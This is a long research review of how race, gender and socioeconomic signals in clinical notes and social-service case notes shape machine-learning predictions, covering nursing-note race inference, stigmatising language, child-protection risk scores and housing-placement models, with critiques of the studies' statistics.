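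In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, a language model, to detect dementia from transcripts of older people describing a picture or talking about their health. In one set of tests, they made dementia more common among one gender in the training data and reversed the ratio in the test data. Both datasets had equal numbers of men and women, and of people with and without dementia. To reduce the model's reliance on gender, they identified the weights that changed most when they trained the model to predict gender, and set some of them to zero. This narrowed the difference between men and women in false positive rates under various shifts between training and test data, but made dementia detection slightly worse.

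They also found that, before they introduced any shift, the area under the precision–recall curve differed between men and women by 0.055 in one dataset and 0.152 in the other. Differences of 0.068 and 0.102 remained after they balanced the data. They attribute this to confounding by gender. Alternatively, dementia may affect the speech of men and women differently, in which case balancing should not be expected to help. The samples are also small, with 290 speakers in one dataset and 70 in the other.

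## Nursing notes and the race of patients

The dementia experiments used only 360 speakers, whereas hospitals hold millions of notes about patients whose race is recorded. Researchers can use these notes to study how racial information gets into ordinary professional writing. Staff write the notes, so the wording depends on how they see and treat a patient as well as on the patient's condition.

### Predicting race from redacted notes

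In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model could infer patients' race from redacted nursing notes. They used notes on 28,032 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, taken from the public MIMIC-III database, and on 29,807 patients at Columbia University Medical Center in New York. All the patients had described themselves as Black or White. About 10% of the Boston patients and 20% of the New York patients were Black.

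To decide what to delete, the researchers trained a classifier on the original notes, read through its most predictive words and picked out those that named a race: "African-American", "African", "Black", "Creole", "Caucasian" and "White". They also deleted area codes, neighbourhoods such as Harlem and the names of some hospitals from the New York notes.

They then pooled each patient's notes, an average of 24 in Boston and 119 in New York, and counted the words. Their best model combined logistic regression with decision trees. On patients held back from training, it distinguished Black from White patients with an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. The AUC stayed above 0.7 in every hospital unit and among patients with diabetes, hypertension, chronic lung disease or obesity, so no single illness explains the result. The AUC was 0.81 for newborns in intensive care in Boston, although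 their notes can only describe their bodies, families and care.

Further deletions weakened the signal but did not remove it. Removing the common words about skin from the Boston notes lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.76, and removing the 25 most predictive words for each race left it at 0.73.

### What the predictive words describe

The table sorts some of the revealing words by subject.

| Subject | More typical of notes about Black patients | More typical of notes about White patients |
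|---|---|---|
| Illness | sickle, asthma, hypertension, obese | hypothyroidism, anxiety |
| Skin | mongolian | reddened, pale, bruising, rash |
| Family, religion and language | family members, baptist, bible | husband, spouse, kosher, hebrew, russian |
| Judgments | difficult, demanding | loving and caring |

There is good reason to let a model use most of the words about illness. Sickle cell disease is more common in Black people and changes the treatment a patient needs, so the term is relevant whatever it reveals about race. "Anxiety" is less straightforward, because Adam and colleagues point to research showing that clinicians underdiagnose anxiety disorders in Black patients. The word's absence from a note may only mean that nobody asked the patient about it.

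The words about skin raise a similar problem. "Mongolian" refers to a harmless birthmark that is common in babies with darker skin, and does little to help predict outcomes. But redness, paleness and bruising are symptoms that staff should record in every patient, and Adam and colleagues see no clinical reason for them to be rarer in Black patients. Dermatology textbooks contain few pictures of dark skin, so nurses may be overlooking these signs on it. If so, a note that doesn't mention redness is weaker evidence of healthy skin when the patient is Black, and a model that predicts pressure injuries from notes would underestimate Black patients' risk. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether nurses miss these symptoms.

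Religion and family rarely affect the course of an illness, though having a spouse at home can matter when a hospital plans a discharge. The difference in family words arises partly because more of the White women were married. But even among married women in Boston, "husband" appeared in the notes of 64% of White patients and 50% of Black patients, and "family members" appeared in the notes of 14% and 22%, respectively.

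Some phrases that sound like judgments are clinical observations. A "difficult stick" is a patient whose veins are hard to find with a needle, and the phrase appeared in the notes of 2.4% of Black and 1.1% of White patients in Boston. "Very difficult" was also more common for Black patients (4.9% against 3.9%), as was "demanding" in New York (1.2% against 0.5%). When the researchers added a sentence that began "Loving and caring" to a note about a Black patient, a language model's prediction of the patient's race changed from Black to White.

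Each of these words only weakly predicts race. If a word appears in the notes of a fraction *a* of patients in one group and a smaller fraction *b* in the other, its presence alone predicts the group with an AUC of 0.5 + (*a* − *b*)/2. This AUC is 0.57 for "husband" among married women and less than 0.51 for "demanding". A model reaches 0.83 by combining many words, so deleting the 50 strongest had a limited effect.

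### Physicians' guesses

Adam and colleagues also asked 42 physicians to guess patients' race from ten redacted Boston notes, half of them about Black patients. The physicians were right 54% of the time. They identified 70% of the White patients and 37% of the Black patients, probably because they guessed "White" when in doubt. They called about three-quarters of their answers complete guesses. When they said they had "some idea", they were right only 40% of the time.

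The researchers conclude that a human reviewer would probably not notice a model relying on race. This is plausible, since few people would recognise "members" or "reddened" as a racial signal. But the survey doesn't show that models outperform physicians on the same notes. The researchers chose four notes that the model had classified correctly, four it had misclassified and two on which it was close to 50–50, so its own accuracy on these ten notes would have been about 50%.

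### A simulated treatment decision

A model that can infer race may not use it. To test whether it does, Adam and colleagues combined real notes with an invented treatment decision. They took all 2,014 Black adults in the Boston data and a random sample of 2,014 White adults. They randomly assigned half of the patients a condition that called for treatment, such as acute pain requiring painkillers. The condition was equally common in both groups.

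Next they decided who had received the treatment, at rates that depended on race. In the mildest version, 80% of eligible White patients and 70% of eligible Black patients got it. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of the patients to predict treatment from the redacted notes and a column that recorded the condition, then compared the model's recommendations for Black and White patients in the remaining 20%. They repeated this 100 times for each of several levels of bias.

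The model recommended treatment less often for Black patients. A 10-point disparity in the training decisions produced a gap of about 3 points in the recommendations, and a 30-point disparity produced a gap of nearly 10. The model could have made equal recommendations using the condition column alone, but the wording of the notes helped it match the biased decisions more closely.

The gap shrinks because the notes reveal race imperfectly. For an eligible patient in the mildest version, the best estimate of the probability of treatment is

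P(treated ∣ notes) = 0.7 + 0.1 × P(White ∣ notes).

If race could be predicted perfectly from the notes, the last term would be 0.1 for every White patient and 0 for every Black patient, and the full 10-point gap would return. If the notes contained no information about race, the term would be 0.05 for everyone and there would be no gap. If P(White ∣ notes) averaged 0.65 for White patients and 0.35 for Black patients, the gap would be 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 points.

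The figure of "about a third" is not a general rule. The model had only about 3,200 training patients and a vocabulary of 54,432 words, so it probably learned less about race than the notes contain, and with more data it would reproduce more of the bias. The gap also depends on how a developer turns probabilities into recommendations. With a cutoff at 50%, a model that estimated these probabilities perfectly would recommend treatment for every eligible patient, because even 70% is above the cutoff.

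The simulation demonstrates one of the three routes to harm described at the start of the report, the transmission of label bias. It does not demonstrate a loss of accuracy, because the test records had the same bias as the training records. It also can't show how large the effect is in practice, because real treatment decisions depend on many clinical details in the notes, and those details could weaken the influence of race on the model.

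### Negative descriptions of patients

Several studies have counted judgmental language in medical records. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, found stigmatising language in 2.5% of 48,651 hospital admission notes. It was more common in notes about Black patients for every medical condition they studied.

Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022) took more account of context in *Negative Patient Descriptors*. They searched 40,113 notes about 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre for 15 descriptors, such as "agitated", "noncompliant" and "refuse". These words can be harmless, as in "non-compliant balloon". They therefore labelled 6,818 sentences as negative, positive or unrelated to the patient's behaviour, and trained a classifier to label the rest.

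About 8% of patients had at least one negative descriptor. After adjustment for age, sex, insurance, general health and other characteristics, the odds of having one were 2.54 times as high for Black patients as for White patients. Leaving out patients with delirium, substance use or mental health diagnoses raised the ratio to 2.88. Patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, had 2.66 times the odds of privately insured patients. Negative descriptors can therefore be a proxy for socioeconomic status as well as race.

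Copied text may amplify these differences. Sun and colleagues cite a study in which staff had typed only 18% of the text in inpatient progress notes and imported most of the rest from earlier documents. A remark made at admission can therefore recur throughout a patient's stay, and a model that counts words will give it more weight with each copy.

In *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient Descriptors*, Tabaie, Thomas and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in maternity care. They examined 190,026 notes about 9,302 women who gave birth at two hospitals in Washington, DC, and found negative descriptors for 444 of the women. The adjusted odds of having a negative descriptor were 2.05 times as high for Black women as for White women, and 1.59 times as high for women with public insurance as for those with commercial insurance. The count of 444 is probably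 too low, since the classifier found only 61% of the negative sentences in a test.

The odds were also 1.40 times as high for women who had severe complications or returned to hospital within 42 days, so a model trained to predict complications could make use of the descriptors. Tabaie and colleagues note that "agitated" can be a warning sign of low blood sugar or lack of oxygen. In that case the word is medically relevant and should predict complications elsewhere too. Alternatively, staff may take symptoms less seriously when they regard a patient as difficult. The word would then predict complications because it marks patients who receive poor care, and only as long as staff behave this way.

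In *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes*, Black patients had higher odds of stigmatising language in their notes, but also 1.19 times the odds of language that respected their preferences or autonomy. Deleting only the stigmatising language would therefore leave a racial difference in the text.

Clinical vocabulary can also differ by patients' race. In *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research*, Davenport, Sirrianni and Chisolm (2024) searched the primary care notes of 44,244 children in Ohio for 178 words and phrases about sleep. A model given only the presence or absence of these terms predicted which of six racial and ethnic categories each child belonged to, with an average AUC of 0.72.

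The notes on White children tended to name specific sleep problems that would lead to a referral. For children from minority groups, the characteristic terms were more often broad descriptions or daytime signs such as napping, irritability and inattention. Compared with White children, Black children had 0.59 times the odds of having a term about sleep quality in a note, but 1.16 times the odds of having one about daytime sleepiness. Davenport and colleagues did not train a model to detect sleep disorders, but one trained on specialists' diagnoses might learn to rely on the specific terms and miss children whose doctors wrote only about irritability.

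### Stigmatising language and outcome prediction

Such language could also make predictions less accurate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Echoes of Biases*, using a language model to predict from MIMIC-III notes whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. Death is a recorded fact rather than a clinician's opinion, so prejudice can't distort the label the way it can distort a record of treatment.

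They searched the notes for 33 stigmatising terms, most of them from the list that Himmelstein and colleagues used. Adding a statement that a patient was Black lowered the predicted probability of death by about 16%, whereas adding that the patient was Caucasian had almost no effect. The difference nearly disappeared when they removed the stigmatising terms. They then retrained the model on data without the terms. For predictions based on the first 24 hours in intensive care, the difference in F1 between Black and White patients fell from 2.97 to 0.05 percentage points, and overall performance improved.

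This is direct evidence that the language can worsen predictions for Black patients. However, the list of terms includes "compliance", "adherent", "narcotics" and "user", which often appear in neutral or positive statements, so some of the benefit may have come from removing ambiguous words. The researchers also found that clinicians who shared patients with many colleagues were more likely to use the terms, and that removing only these clinicians' stigmatising language improved the model further. This suggests that a sentence's effect on predictions depends on who wrote it as well as on its wording, though it does not explain why.

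### Newer language models

This kind of wording still affects more capable models. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested nine leading language models on clinical notes with the same medical facts but different phrasing. The models recommended less comprehensive care when the phrasing was stigmatising. Clinicians react similarly. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment by Anna Goddu and colleagues in which clinicians who read a stigmatising note planned less aggressive pain treatment. If staff use such language more often about Black patients, it can lower the standard of care those patients receive. Records of that care may later become the labels for another model.

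Race also remains detectable inside newer models. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave hospital discharge notes to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and tried to predict patients' recorded race from the lists of numbers the model computed. After special training, predictions from one list were close to the 20% accuracy expected by chance among five groups. Race was still substantially easier to predict from another list, an average over the whole input, and developers often use such averages as embeddings. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (2025) identifies individual components inside two versions of Google's Gemma-2 that help predict whether a hospital summary is about a Black patient.

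A model's explanation for inferring someone's race sometimes contains a stereotype. In an example from *Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (2024), LLaMA-3 inferred a speaker's race from a conversation. Its explanation cited "ain't" and "gonna" as features of African American English, but also described frustration over an apartment leak as typical of African American culture. The explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

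These tendencies don't necessarily produce unequal accuracy. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* compares how accurately GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash diagnosed patients of different races from text. Four of the 108 comparisons were statistically significant, none of them for GPT-5, and about five would be significant by chance. This is compatible with *Artificial Intolerance*, because a model may diagnose equally well across racial groups and still recommend less care for a patient whom a clinician has described as uncooperative.

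### Bias, variance and noise

An accuracy gap between groups can also arise without any prejudice in the notes. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts:

error in group g = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible predictions from the available features. Bias measures how far a type of model falls short of those predictions, as when a straight line can't follow a curve. This is the statistical sense of the word and is unrelated to label bias. Researchers measure it by comparing the best predictions with the majority vote of many models, each trained on a different random sample. Variance measures how much the individual models deviate from that vote. For yes-or-no predictions, the terms need weights, because a deviation from a wrong majority vote corrects an error.

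The gap between groups A and B is then

∣(N_A − N_B) + (B_A − B_B) + (V_A − V_B)∣.

A more flexible model can reduce the part of the gap that comes from bias, and more training data can reduce the part that comes from variance. If the groups differ in noise, equalising their errors requires either additional information or worse predictions for someone. Chen, Johansson and Sontag therefore argue that developers should look for better features before imposing a fairness constraint, which often narrows a gap by making one group's predictions worse.

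A model trained on notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care predicted death in hospital for 25,879 patients in MIMIC-III with an AUC of 0.81, but its error rates differed among the five ethnic groups. White patients made up 71% of the data, but Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate. The error rate for Black patients was quite different from that for Hispanic patients, even though similar shares of the two groups died (10.3% and 10.9%). Error rates ranged across ethnic groups from 12% to 30% among patients whose notes dealt largely with cancer, and from 5% to 20% among cardiac patients.

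Errors fell in every group as the training set grew, and some of the gaps between groups narrowed. In another experiment, on book reviews, ratings were harder to predict for books by women (a mean squared error of 0.358, compared with 0.224 for books by men), and the researchers estimated that collecting more reviews of women's books could eliminate the gap. The evidence that better features would help is weaker. The researchers propose looking for new variables for groups such as cancer patients, but they did not test any in the mortality experiment.

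Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The reported figures imply only about 250 deaths among Black patients in the whole dataset, and a test set with a quarter of the patients would contain about 60 of them. Differences of a few points between racial groups, like the one in *Echoes of Biases*, are hard to measure reliably with so few deaths.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag also leave label bias out of their analysis, and it can make their advice harmful. In the mildest version of Adam and colleagues' simulation, the best guess for any eligible patient is that they received treatment. This guess is wrong for 20% of White patients and 30% of Black patients. Under Chen, Johansson and Sontag's method, the 10-point gap would be attributed to noise, and the remedy would be to collect more features. Suppose negative descriptors in the notes indicated which Black patients had gone without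 treatment. Adding them would raise measured accuracy and narrow the gap in errors, but only because the model had learned to deny treatment to the same patients.

### Insurance and the frequency of outcomes

In *Can AI Help Reduce Disparities in General Medical and Mental Health Care?*, Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi (2019) extended the analysis of the same intensive care patients to gender and insurance type, their proxy for socioeconomic status. They also used 4,214 notes to predict whether psychiatric patients at a New England hospital would return within 30 days.

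The researchers first sorted the words in the notes into topics. In intensive care, kidney problems were about four times as prominent in notes about Black patients as in notes about White patients, and cancer was most prominent for Asian patients. In psychiatry, anxiety and chronic pain were more prominent for White patients, and psychosis for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients. The researchers regard these patterns as consistent with known differences in health. This is reasonable for kidney disease, but a psychiatric diagnosis depends more on a clinician's judgment, so the psychiatric topics may partly reflect differences in how clinicians diagnose.

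The intensive care notes alone predicted death with an AUC of 0.84. Adding age, race, gender and insurance type raised it only to 0.85. Either the notes already contained most of the useful information in those columns, or the columns contained little to begin with. Either way, deleting the columns would hardly change the model's accuracy.

Error rates in intensive care were higher for women than for men, and much higher for patients with public insurance than for those with private insurance. In psychiatry, only the difference by insurance was statistically significant, and privately insured patients had the higher error rate. In both settings, the predicted event was more common in the group with the higher error rate.

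Differences in death rates may explain much of the difference in error rates, since even a model that predicted survival for everyone would make more errors in the group with more deaths. Chen, Szolovits and Ghassemi instead suggest that notes work better for groups that use a type of care more regularly, but those groups had the higher error rates. Separate false negative and false positive rates would be more informative than the overall error rate.

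### Race in vital signs and short complaints

Removing the text fields from a hospital's tables would not remove all the information about race. In *Bias in vital signs?*, Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) predicted race from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation in the first 24 hours of intensive care. The groups of 844 Black and 844 White patients were similar in age, sex ratio, diagnosis and severity of illness. The best model had an AUC of 0.74, but logistic regression reached only 0.61, so a developer who checked for proxies with a linear model would have missed much of the signal.

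Pulse oximetry was the most informative measurement. It estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, and skin colour affects its readings. A model using pulse oximetry with heart and breathing rates had an AUC of 0.72, which fell to 0.60 when the researchers replaced pulse oximetry with oxygen measurements from an arterial line. A model restricted to invasive measurements still reached 0.64, and the researchers could not identify why. The choice of which patients receive an arterial line may play a part.

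The AUC of 0.74 is not directly comparable with the 0.83 for nursing notes, because Adam and colleagues did not match their patients. Oximeter readings present the same difficulty as the words about skin. If the device overestimates oxygen in patients with darker skin, the same reading means something different for Black and White patients.

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, used a table of 376,211 visits to the emergency department of the Boston hospital. Each row had a short text field with the patient's main complaint, along with vital signs, age, sex and other structured features. The label was whether staff admitted the patient, which happened in 43% of visits by White patients, 29% by Black patients and 25% by Hispanic patients.

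Adding a race column barely changed the AUC, from 0.838 to 0.839. But it raised the predicted probability of admission by an average of 1.9 percentage points for White patients, and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. The other columns were therefore not complete proxies for race, probably because a complaint of a few words contains much less information about race than many nursing notes do. Licoppe and colleagues can't tell whether the lower predictions for Black and Hispanic patients reflect unequal treatment or differences in illness that the table doesn't record, because the label is a decision by hospital staff.

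## Case notes in child protection and homelessness services

Labels in social services are often decisions, like hospital admission in Licoppe and colleagues' table. An agency decides whether to remove a child from home, and housing providers decide whom to accept. Caseworkers keep long written records of the people these decisions affect. Two studies add such notes to a real table of structured features and compare the results for different groups. Both report that the text left overall disparities unchanged or reduced them. These findings give limited reassurance because the overall figures in the child protection study obscure the results for children who have notes, and the housing study has a very small test set.

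### Wording in notes about Black and White families

*Examining risks of racial biases in NLP tools for child protective services* (Field, Coston and colleagues, 2023) uses 3.1 million notes from one unnamed US county, written between about 2010 and 2020. The process there begins with a referral, a report of concern about a child. Staff decide whether to investigate, and after an investigation a caseworker decides whether the agency should open a case. Most notes record phone calls and visits, and the average case has 128 notes.

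Workers entered each person's race, so the recorded race may differ from how families describe themselves. The researchers counted a referral or case as Black or White if more than half of the people listed on it were recorded as that race. The amount of text did not differ consistently by race. Referrals about Black families had more words (an average of 1,485, against 1,324 for White families), but cases about White families had more words per day (70, against 51 for Black families).

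"Belt", "whooped", "bus", "shelter", "housing" and "school" were more typical of notes about Black families, while "heroin", "methadone", "treatment", "therapist" and "anxiety" were more typical of notes about White families. Much of this difference probably reflects why families came to the agency's attention. Words such as "shelter" and "housing" can also indicate poverty.

Other differences are stylistic. For each word typical of notes about one group, the researchers looked for words that occur in similar contexts but are not typical of that group. In notes about Black families, caseworkers favoured "whooped" over "spanked" and "informed" over "stated". Caseworkers often repeat what people tell them, with or without quotation marks, so some of the wording, including features of African American English, comes from the families.

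A model that counts words can give "whooped" and "spanked" different weights. In a model trained only on notes, "spank", "lice", "furniture" and "unexcused" were among the words with the most extreme weights. Two notes that describe the same punishment could therefore lead to different scores, depending on who was speaking and how closely the caseworker quoted them.

### Adding notes to a risk score

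The county already used a model to help staff decide which referrals to investigate. It scored each child from 1 to 20 on how likely the agency was to remove the child from home within two years if staff investigated. Field and colleagues rebuilt this model with 818 structured features covering demographics, earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health. Each row paired a child with a referral that staff had investigated between April 2010 and July 2014. The training set had 28,769 rows and the test set had 14,417, and no child appeared in both.

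The researchers used notes from earlier referrals and cases, keeping those that mentioned the child's first name and dated from the year before the new referral. They deleted clients' names and masked any other names of people and places that a program detected. Only 27% of the training rows and 29% of the test rows had such notes.

Their main model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. When they gave it 10,000 word columns, it made no use of the structured features. This probably happened because a random forest usually tests only a random selection of columns at each step, and the structured features made up 8% of the total. The researchers then cut the word columns to 1,000, keeping the 500 words with the highest weights in a text-only model and the 500 with the lowest. How much a model relies on text can therefore depend on an incidental detail like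 the number of word columns.

Language models did worse than word counts. Among children with notes, the random forest had an AUC of 0.722 with text and structured features, compared with 0.666 for a model built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. RoBERTa could process only the most recent 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each child's notes. Current models can process a whole file, so this result is weak evidence about them.

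The researchers flagged the highest-scoring quarter of test rows, which matched the county's threshold for mandatory investigation. A false positive is a flagged child whom the agency did not remove within two years, and a miss is an unflagged child whom it did remove. In the table, a positive difference means a higher rate for Black children.

| Measure | All children, no text | All children, with text | Children with notes, no text | Children with notes, with text |
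|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.758 | 0.763 | 0.698 | 0.719 |
| False positive rate | 19.6% | 19.5% | 31.8% | 40.3% |
| Miss rate | 44.0% | 43.6% | 40.5% | 29.8% |
| Black–White difference in false positive rate | 1.1 points | 0.4 points | 2.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Black–White difference in miss rate | −2.9 points | −4.0 points | −0.9 points | −4.4 points |

Across all children, the text improved the AUC slightly. The gap between the shares of Black and White children flagged fell from 3.2 to 2.7 percentage points. Field and colleagues conclude that the text did not increase aggregate racial disparities and may have reduced them. They suggest that a focus on algorithmic bias could distract from other risks, such as the loss of privacy and transparency.

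### The presence of a note as a signal

For children with notes, the false positive rate rose by more than 8 points and the miss rate fell by almost 11, because the model treated having notes as a sign of risk and scored these children higher whether or not the agency later removed them. A child without notes has a zero in all 1,000 word columns, so a decision tree can separate the two groups by splitting on a few common words.

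The threshold flags a fixed quarter of the test set, so each additional flag for a child with notes means one fewer flag for children without them. The reported error rates and precision imply the following shares of children flagged. The gaps were calculated from unrounded figures.

| Children | Black, no text → with text | White, no text → with text | Gap, no text → with text |
|---|---|---|---|
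| With notes | 39.8% → 50.4% | 35.1% → 42.1% | 4.6 → 8.3 points |
| Without notes | 22.4% → 18.0% | 18.5% → 15.4% | 3.9 → 2.6 points |
| All | 27.2% → 26.9% | 24.0% → 24.2% | 3.2 → 2.7 points |

Adding text nearly doubled the gap among children with notes, but the overall gap shrank. One reason is that White children in the test set had notes more often (33%, against 27% of Black children), so a model that gives children with notes higher risk scores shifts flags towards White children as a group. If 30% of each group had notes and the other shares in the table stayed the same, the overall gap would be about 4.1 points without the text and 4.3 with it. The reduction therefore seems to come from the difference in how often each group had notes, and is not evidence that the wording made the model fairer. In a county where Black children have notes more often, the same model could widen the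 overall gap.

The gain in accuracy was also small. Adding the text moved about 370 flags from children without notes to children with them. The model then found about 87 more removals among children with notes and about 80 fewer among those without, a net gain of roughly 7 among some 2,075 removals.

Having notes predicts removal, since the agency removed about 20% of the children with notes and 12% of the others. But notes come from the agency's earlier contact with a family, and that contact depends on who reports families and which reports staff investigate. If teachers or neighbours report poor families more readily, their children will have more notes even if they are in no greater danger. A high risk score can lead to another investigation, which produces more notes and may raise the next score. Field and colleagues warn that adding text could encourage repeated investigation of the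 same families.

The content of the notes also contributed something. Among children who all have notes, the AUC rose from 0.698 to 0.719, which the presence of notes cannot explain because it is the same for every child in the group. The number and length of the notes could account for part of the rise. A developer could separate these effects by training one model with a yes-or-no column for whether a child has notes, another with the amount of text, and a third with the words.

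The researchers describe the racial disparities of the models with and without text as largely comparable. This is fair for the whole test set, but not for children with notes. Among those whom the agency did not remove, the chance of being flagged rose with text from 33.4% to 43.6% for Black children and from 30.7% to 37.4% for White children. The miss rate also fell more for Black children, from 40.6% to 28.2%, than for White children, from 41.5% to 32.7%. Someone who sees an investigation mainly as protection might consider these changes an improvement for Black children, but they also mean a greater chance of an unnecessary investigation for a family that poses no danger to its child.

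### Removal from home as a label

These error rates all treat removal as the correct answer, but removal is a decision by the agency and the courts and does not directly measure whether a child suffered harm. The reported rates imply that the agency removed about 18% of the Black children in the test set and 13% of the White children. Among children with notes, the figures were 24% and 16%. The differences could reflect danger, poverty, biased decisions or a mixture of these. Field and colleagues cite research showing that doctors may report Black children for suspected abuse more often even when injuries are similarly severe, and that agencies investigate referrals about Black children at higher rates.

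If staff remove some Black children unnecessarily, a model that flags those children is scored as correct. This label bias can also change what a calibration test means. Among the children with the highest scores, the agency removed a larger share of Black than of White children, whether or not the model used the text. If removal is taken as the measure of risk, the model underestimates the risk to Black children in this range. But if the agency removes Black children more readily than White children in equal danger, the scores may overstate the danger to Black children.

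For this reason, the researchers also compared the share of each group that the model flagged, which does not require a label. This comparison is also limited, because equal shares would be appropriate only if the two groups needed investigation at the same rate.

Notes can strengthen the influence of past decisions because caseworkers use them to document and justify what they do. In a separate experiment, Field and colleagues added notes on the current referral, most of which workers had written during the investigation. The AUC rose from 0.772 to 0.861 for predicting whether the agency would offer the family services, and from 0.759 to 0.805 for predicting removal. The words with the highest weights included forms of "decision", "hearing", "service" and "crisis". A model given such notes can score well by detecting a decision that staff have already made or are preparing.

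The main experiment uses only notes written before the referral, which avoids the most direct form of this problem. But an old note may contain the reason staff intervened last time, and a model can learn to recommend that they intervene again.

### Predicting housing placements with language models

The second study concerns adults living on the streets of New York. In *Optimal Causal Annotations*, Nwankwo, Goldkind and Zhou (2025) built the dataset with Breaking Ground, a nonprofit whose workers seek out homeless people and try to connect them to housing. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) explains that workers write a note after every outreach attempt. The notes cover first conversations about services, personal details that affect eligibility, and efforts to collect documents for a housing application.

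*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) used records of 471 clients whom workers had seen regularly from 2019 to 2021. The label was the best placement a client had reached by 2021: still on the streets, in another temporary place such as a hospital, in a shelter or transitional housing, or in permanent supportive housing.

The table contained race, ethnicity and gender, so the study tests whether notes change disparities when a model already has this information. The researchers also tried leaving out the protected attributes, but this did not consistently improve accuracy or fairness.

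Four other columns came from the notes and recorded whether a client had taken steps towards a housing application, refused services, held important documents or received benefits. The version "without text" therefore already contained some of the most useful facts in the notes. It may also have contained some of the workers' judgments, because one worker might record a refusal where another would write that the client wanted to talk later.

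The researchers wrote each row out as text and gave it to two Llama models, one with 17 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. Some prompts also contained a language model's summary of the client's earlier notes. The researchers tested both models without further training and also fine-tuned the larger one on examples from the dataset.

Their equal opportunity gap differs from the one used so far. For each group g and outcome c, they calculated

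d(c, g) = |TPR_c(g) − TPR_c|,

where TPR_c is the share of clients with outcome c for whom the model predicted that outcome, and TPR_c(g) is the same share within the group. They reported the mean and the largest of these differences. The numbers are smaller than direct comparisons between groups would be, because the largest group has the most influence on the overall rate. Suppose that there are four men for every woman, and that the rate is 70% for men and 50% for women. The overall rate is then 66%, so the deviations are 4 and 16 points and their mean is 10, half the actual difference.

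| Model | Accuracy, no summaries → with summaries | Mean gap, no summaries → with summaries | Largest gap, no summaries → with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 17B, not fine-tuned | 33.1% → 47.0% | 0.028 → 0.044 | 0.088 → 0.125 |
| Llama 70B, not fine-tuned | 23.2% → 30.8% | 0.012 → 0.039 | 0.112 → 0.109 |
| Llama 70B, fine-tuned | 70.2% → 68.6% | 0.071 → 0.021 | 0.209 → 0.097 |
| Random forest | 61.2% (no summaries) | 0.071 (no summaries) | 0.174 (no summaries) |

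Lee and colleagues emphasise the fine-tuned model, where summaries reduced the mean gap by about 70% with little loss of accuracy. In both models without fine-tuning, however, summaries increased the mean gap. The least accurate model had the smallest mean gap in the table, but it was right less than a quarter of the time, which left little room for differences between groups.

The researchers then changed the prompt to emphasise the client's best placement before 2019, the most useful feature in the random forest. For the fine-tuned model with summaries, accuracy stayed at 68.6%, but the mean gap rose to 0.060 and the largest gap to 0.470. The researchers suggest that past placements reflect historical inequality in access to housing and that the new prompt disrupted the balance the model had learned. However, when the prompt had no summary, the same change reduced the mean gap from 0.071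 to 0.042 and the largest from 0.209 to 0.157, which an explanation based on historical inequality would also have to account for.

### How much a test on 71 clients can support

Chance could account for both. The researchers used 15% of the 471 clients for testing, or about 71 people. The dataset had roughly four men for every woman, so the test set would have had about 14 women, or three or four for each of the four outcomes if they were evenly spread.

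When a group has three clients with a given outcome, one changed prediction moves its true positive rate by 33 points. If a model identified 70% of clients with that outcome regardless of group, the observed rate in a random group of three would still differ from 70% by about 21 points on average. A largest gap of 0.470 could therefore come from errors on one or two people.

The accuracy figures are somewhat more reliable but still imprecise. The difference between 70.2% and 68.6% is about one client. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy of 70% on 71 clients is about 11 points either way, so even the fine-tuned model's lead of about six clients over the random forest is uncertain. The large gains from fine-tuning are much less likely to be due to chance.

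The published accuracies do not correspond to whole numbers of clients out of 71, so they may be averages over several runs. Averaging would reduce the randomness in the models' answers, but if every run used the same test clients, there would still be only about 14 women. The mean gap can also be misleadingly small, because if a model never predicts an outcome, its true positive rate for that outcome is zero in every group, which adds a gap of zero to the mean.

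Lee and colleagues conclude that developers can safely use note summaries in this setting. Their results are compatible with that, but also with summaries having no effect on disparities or making them worse. They could get a better estimate from the same records by using cross-validation to test each client once. This would raise the number of women tested from about 14 to about 94, though some outcomes might still include few women.

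### Why the two settings may differ

The presence of notes was a signal in the child protection data, where 71% of the children in the test set had none, but it cannot work the same way in the housing data. Everyone in the housing dataset had regular contact with outreach workers, so everyone should have notes. The number of earlier contacts might be informative there too, but the housing table already had a column for it.

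The notes also differed in detail. Those in the housing study were short and heavily redacted, with names and most specific locations removed. Lee and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to longer or more narrative notes. They report that the models did not mention race or gender when asked to explain their predictions, but this is weak evidence because an explanation may omit information that affected the prediction. Redaction alone offers limited reassurance because models inferred race well from redacted nursing notes.

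Using language models to summarize case notes can also introduce errors. Nwankwo and colleagues found that models with 12 billion and 235 billion parameters underestimated clients' progress towards a housing application when they classified notes without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the smaller model on expert labels reduced this underestimation and made the model more accurate than the larger one. If models miss more progress in some groups' notes than in others', predictions based on their summaries will reflect the difference.

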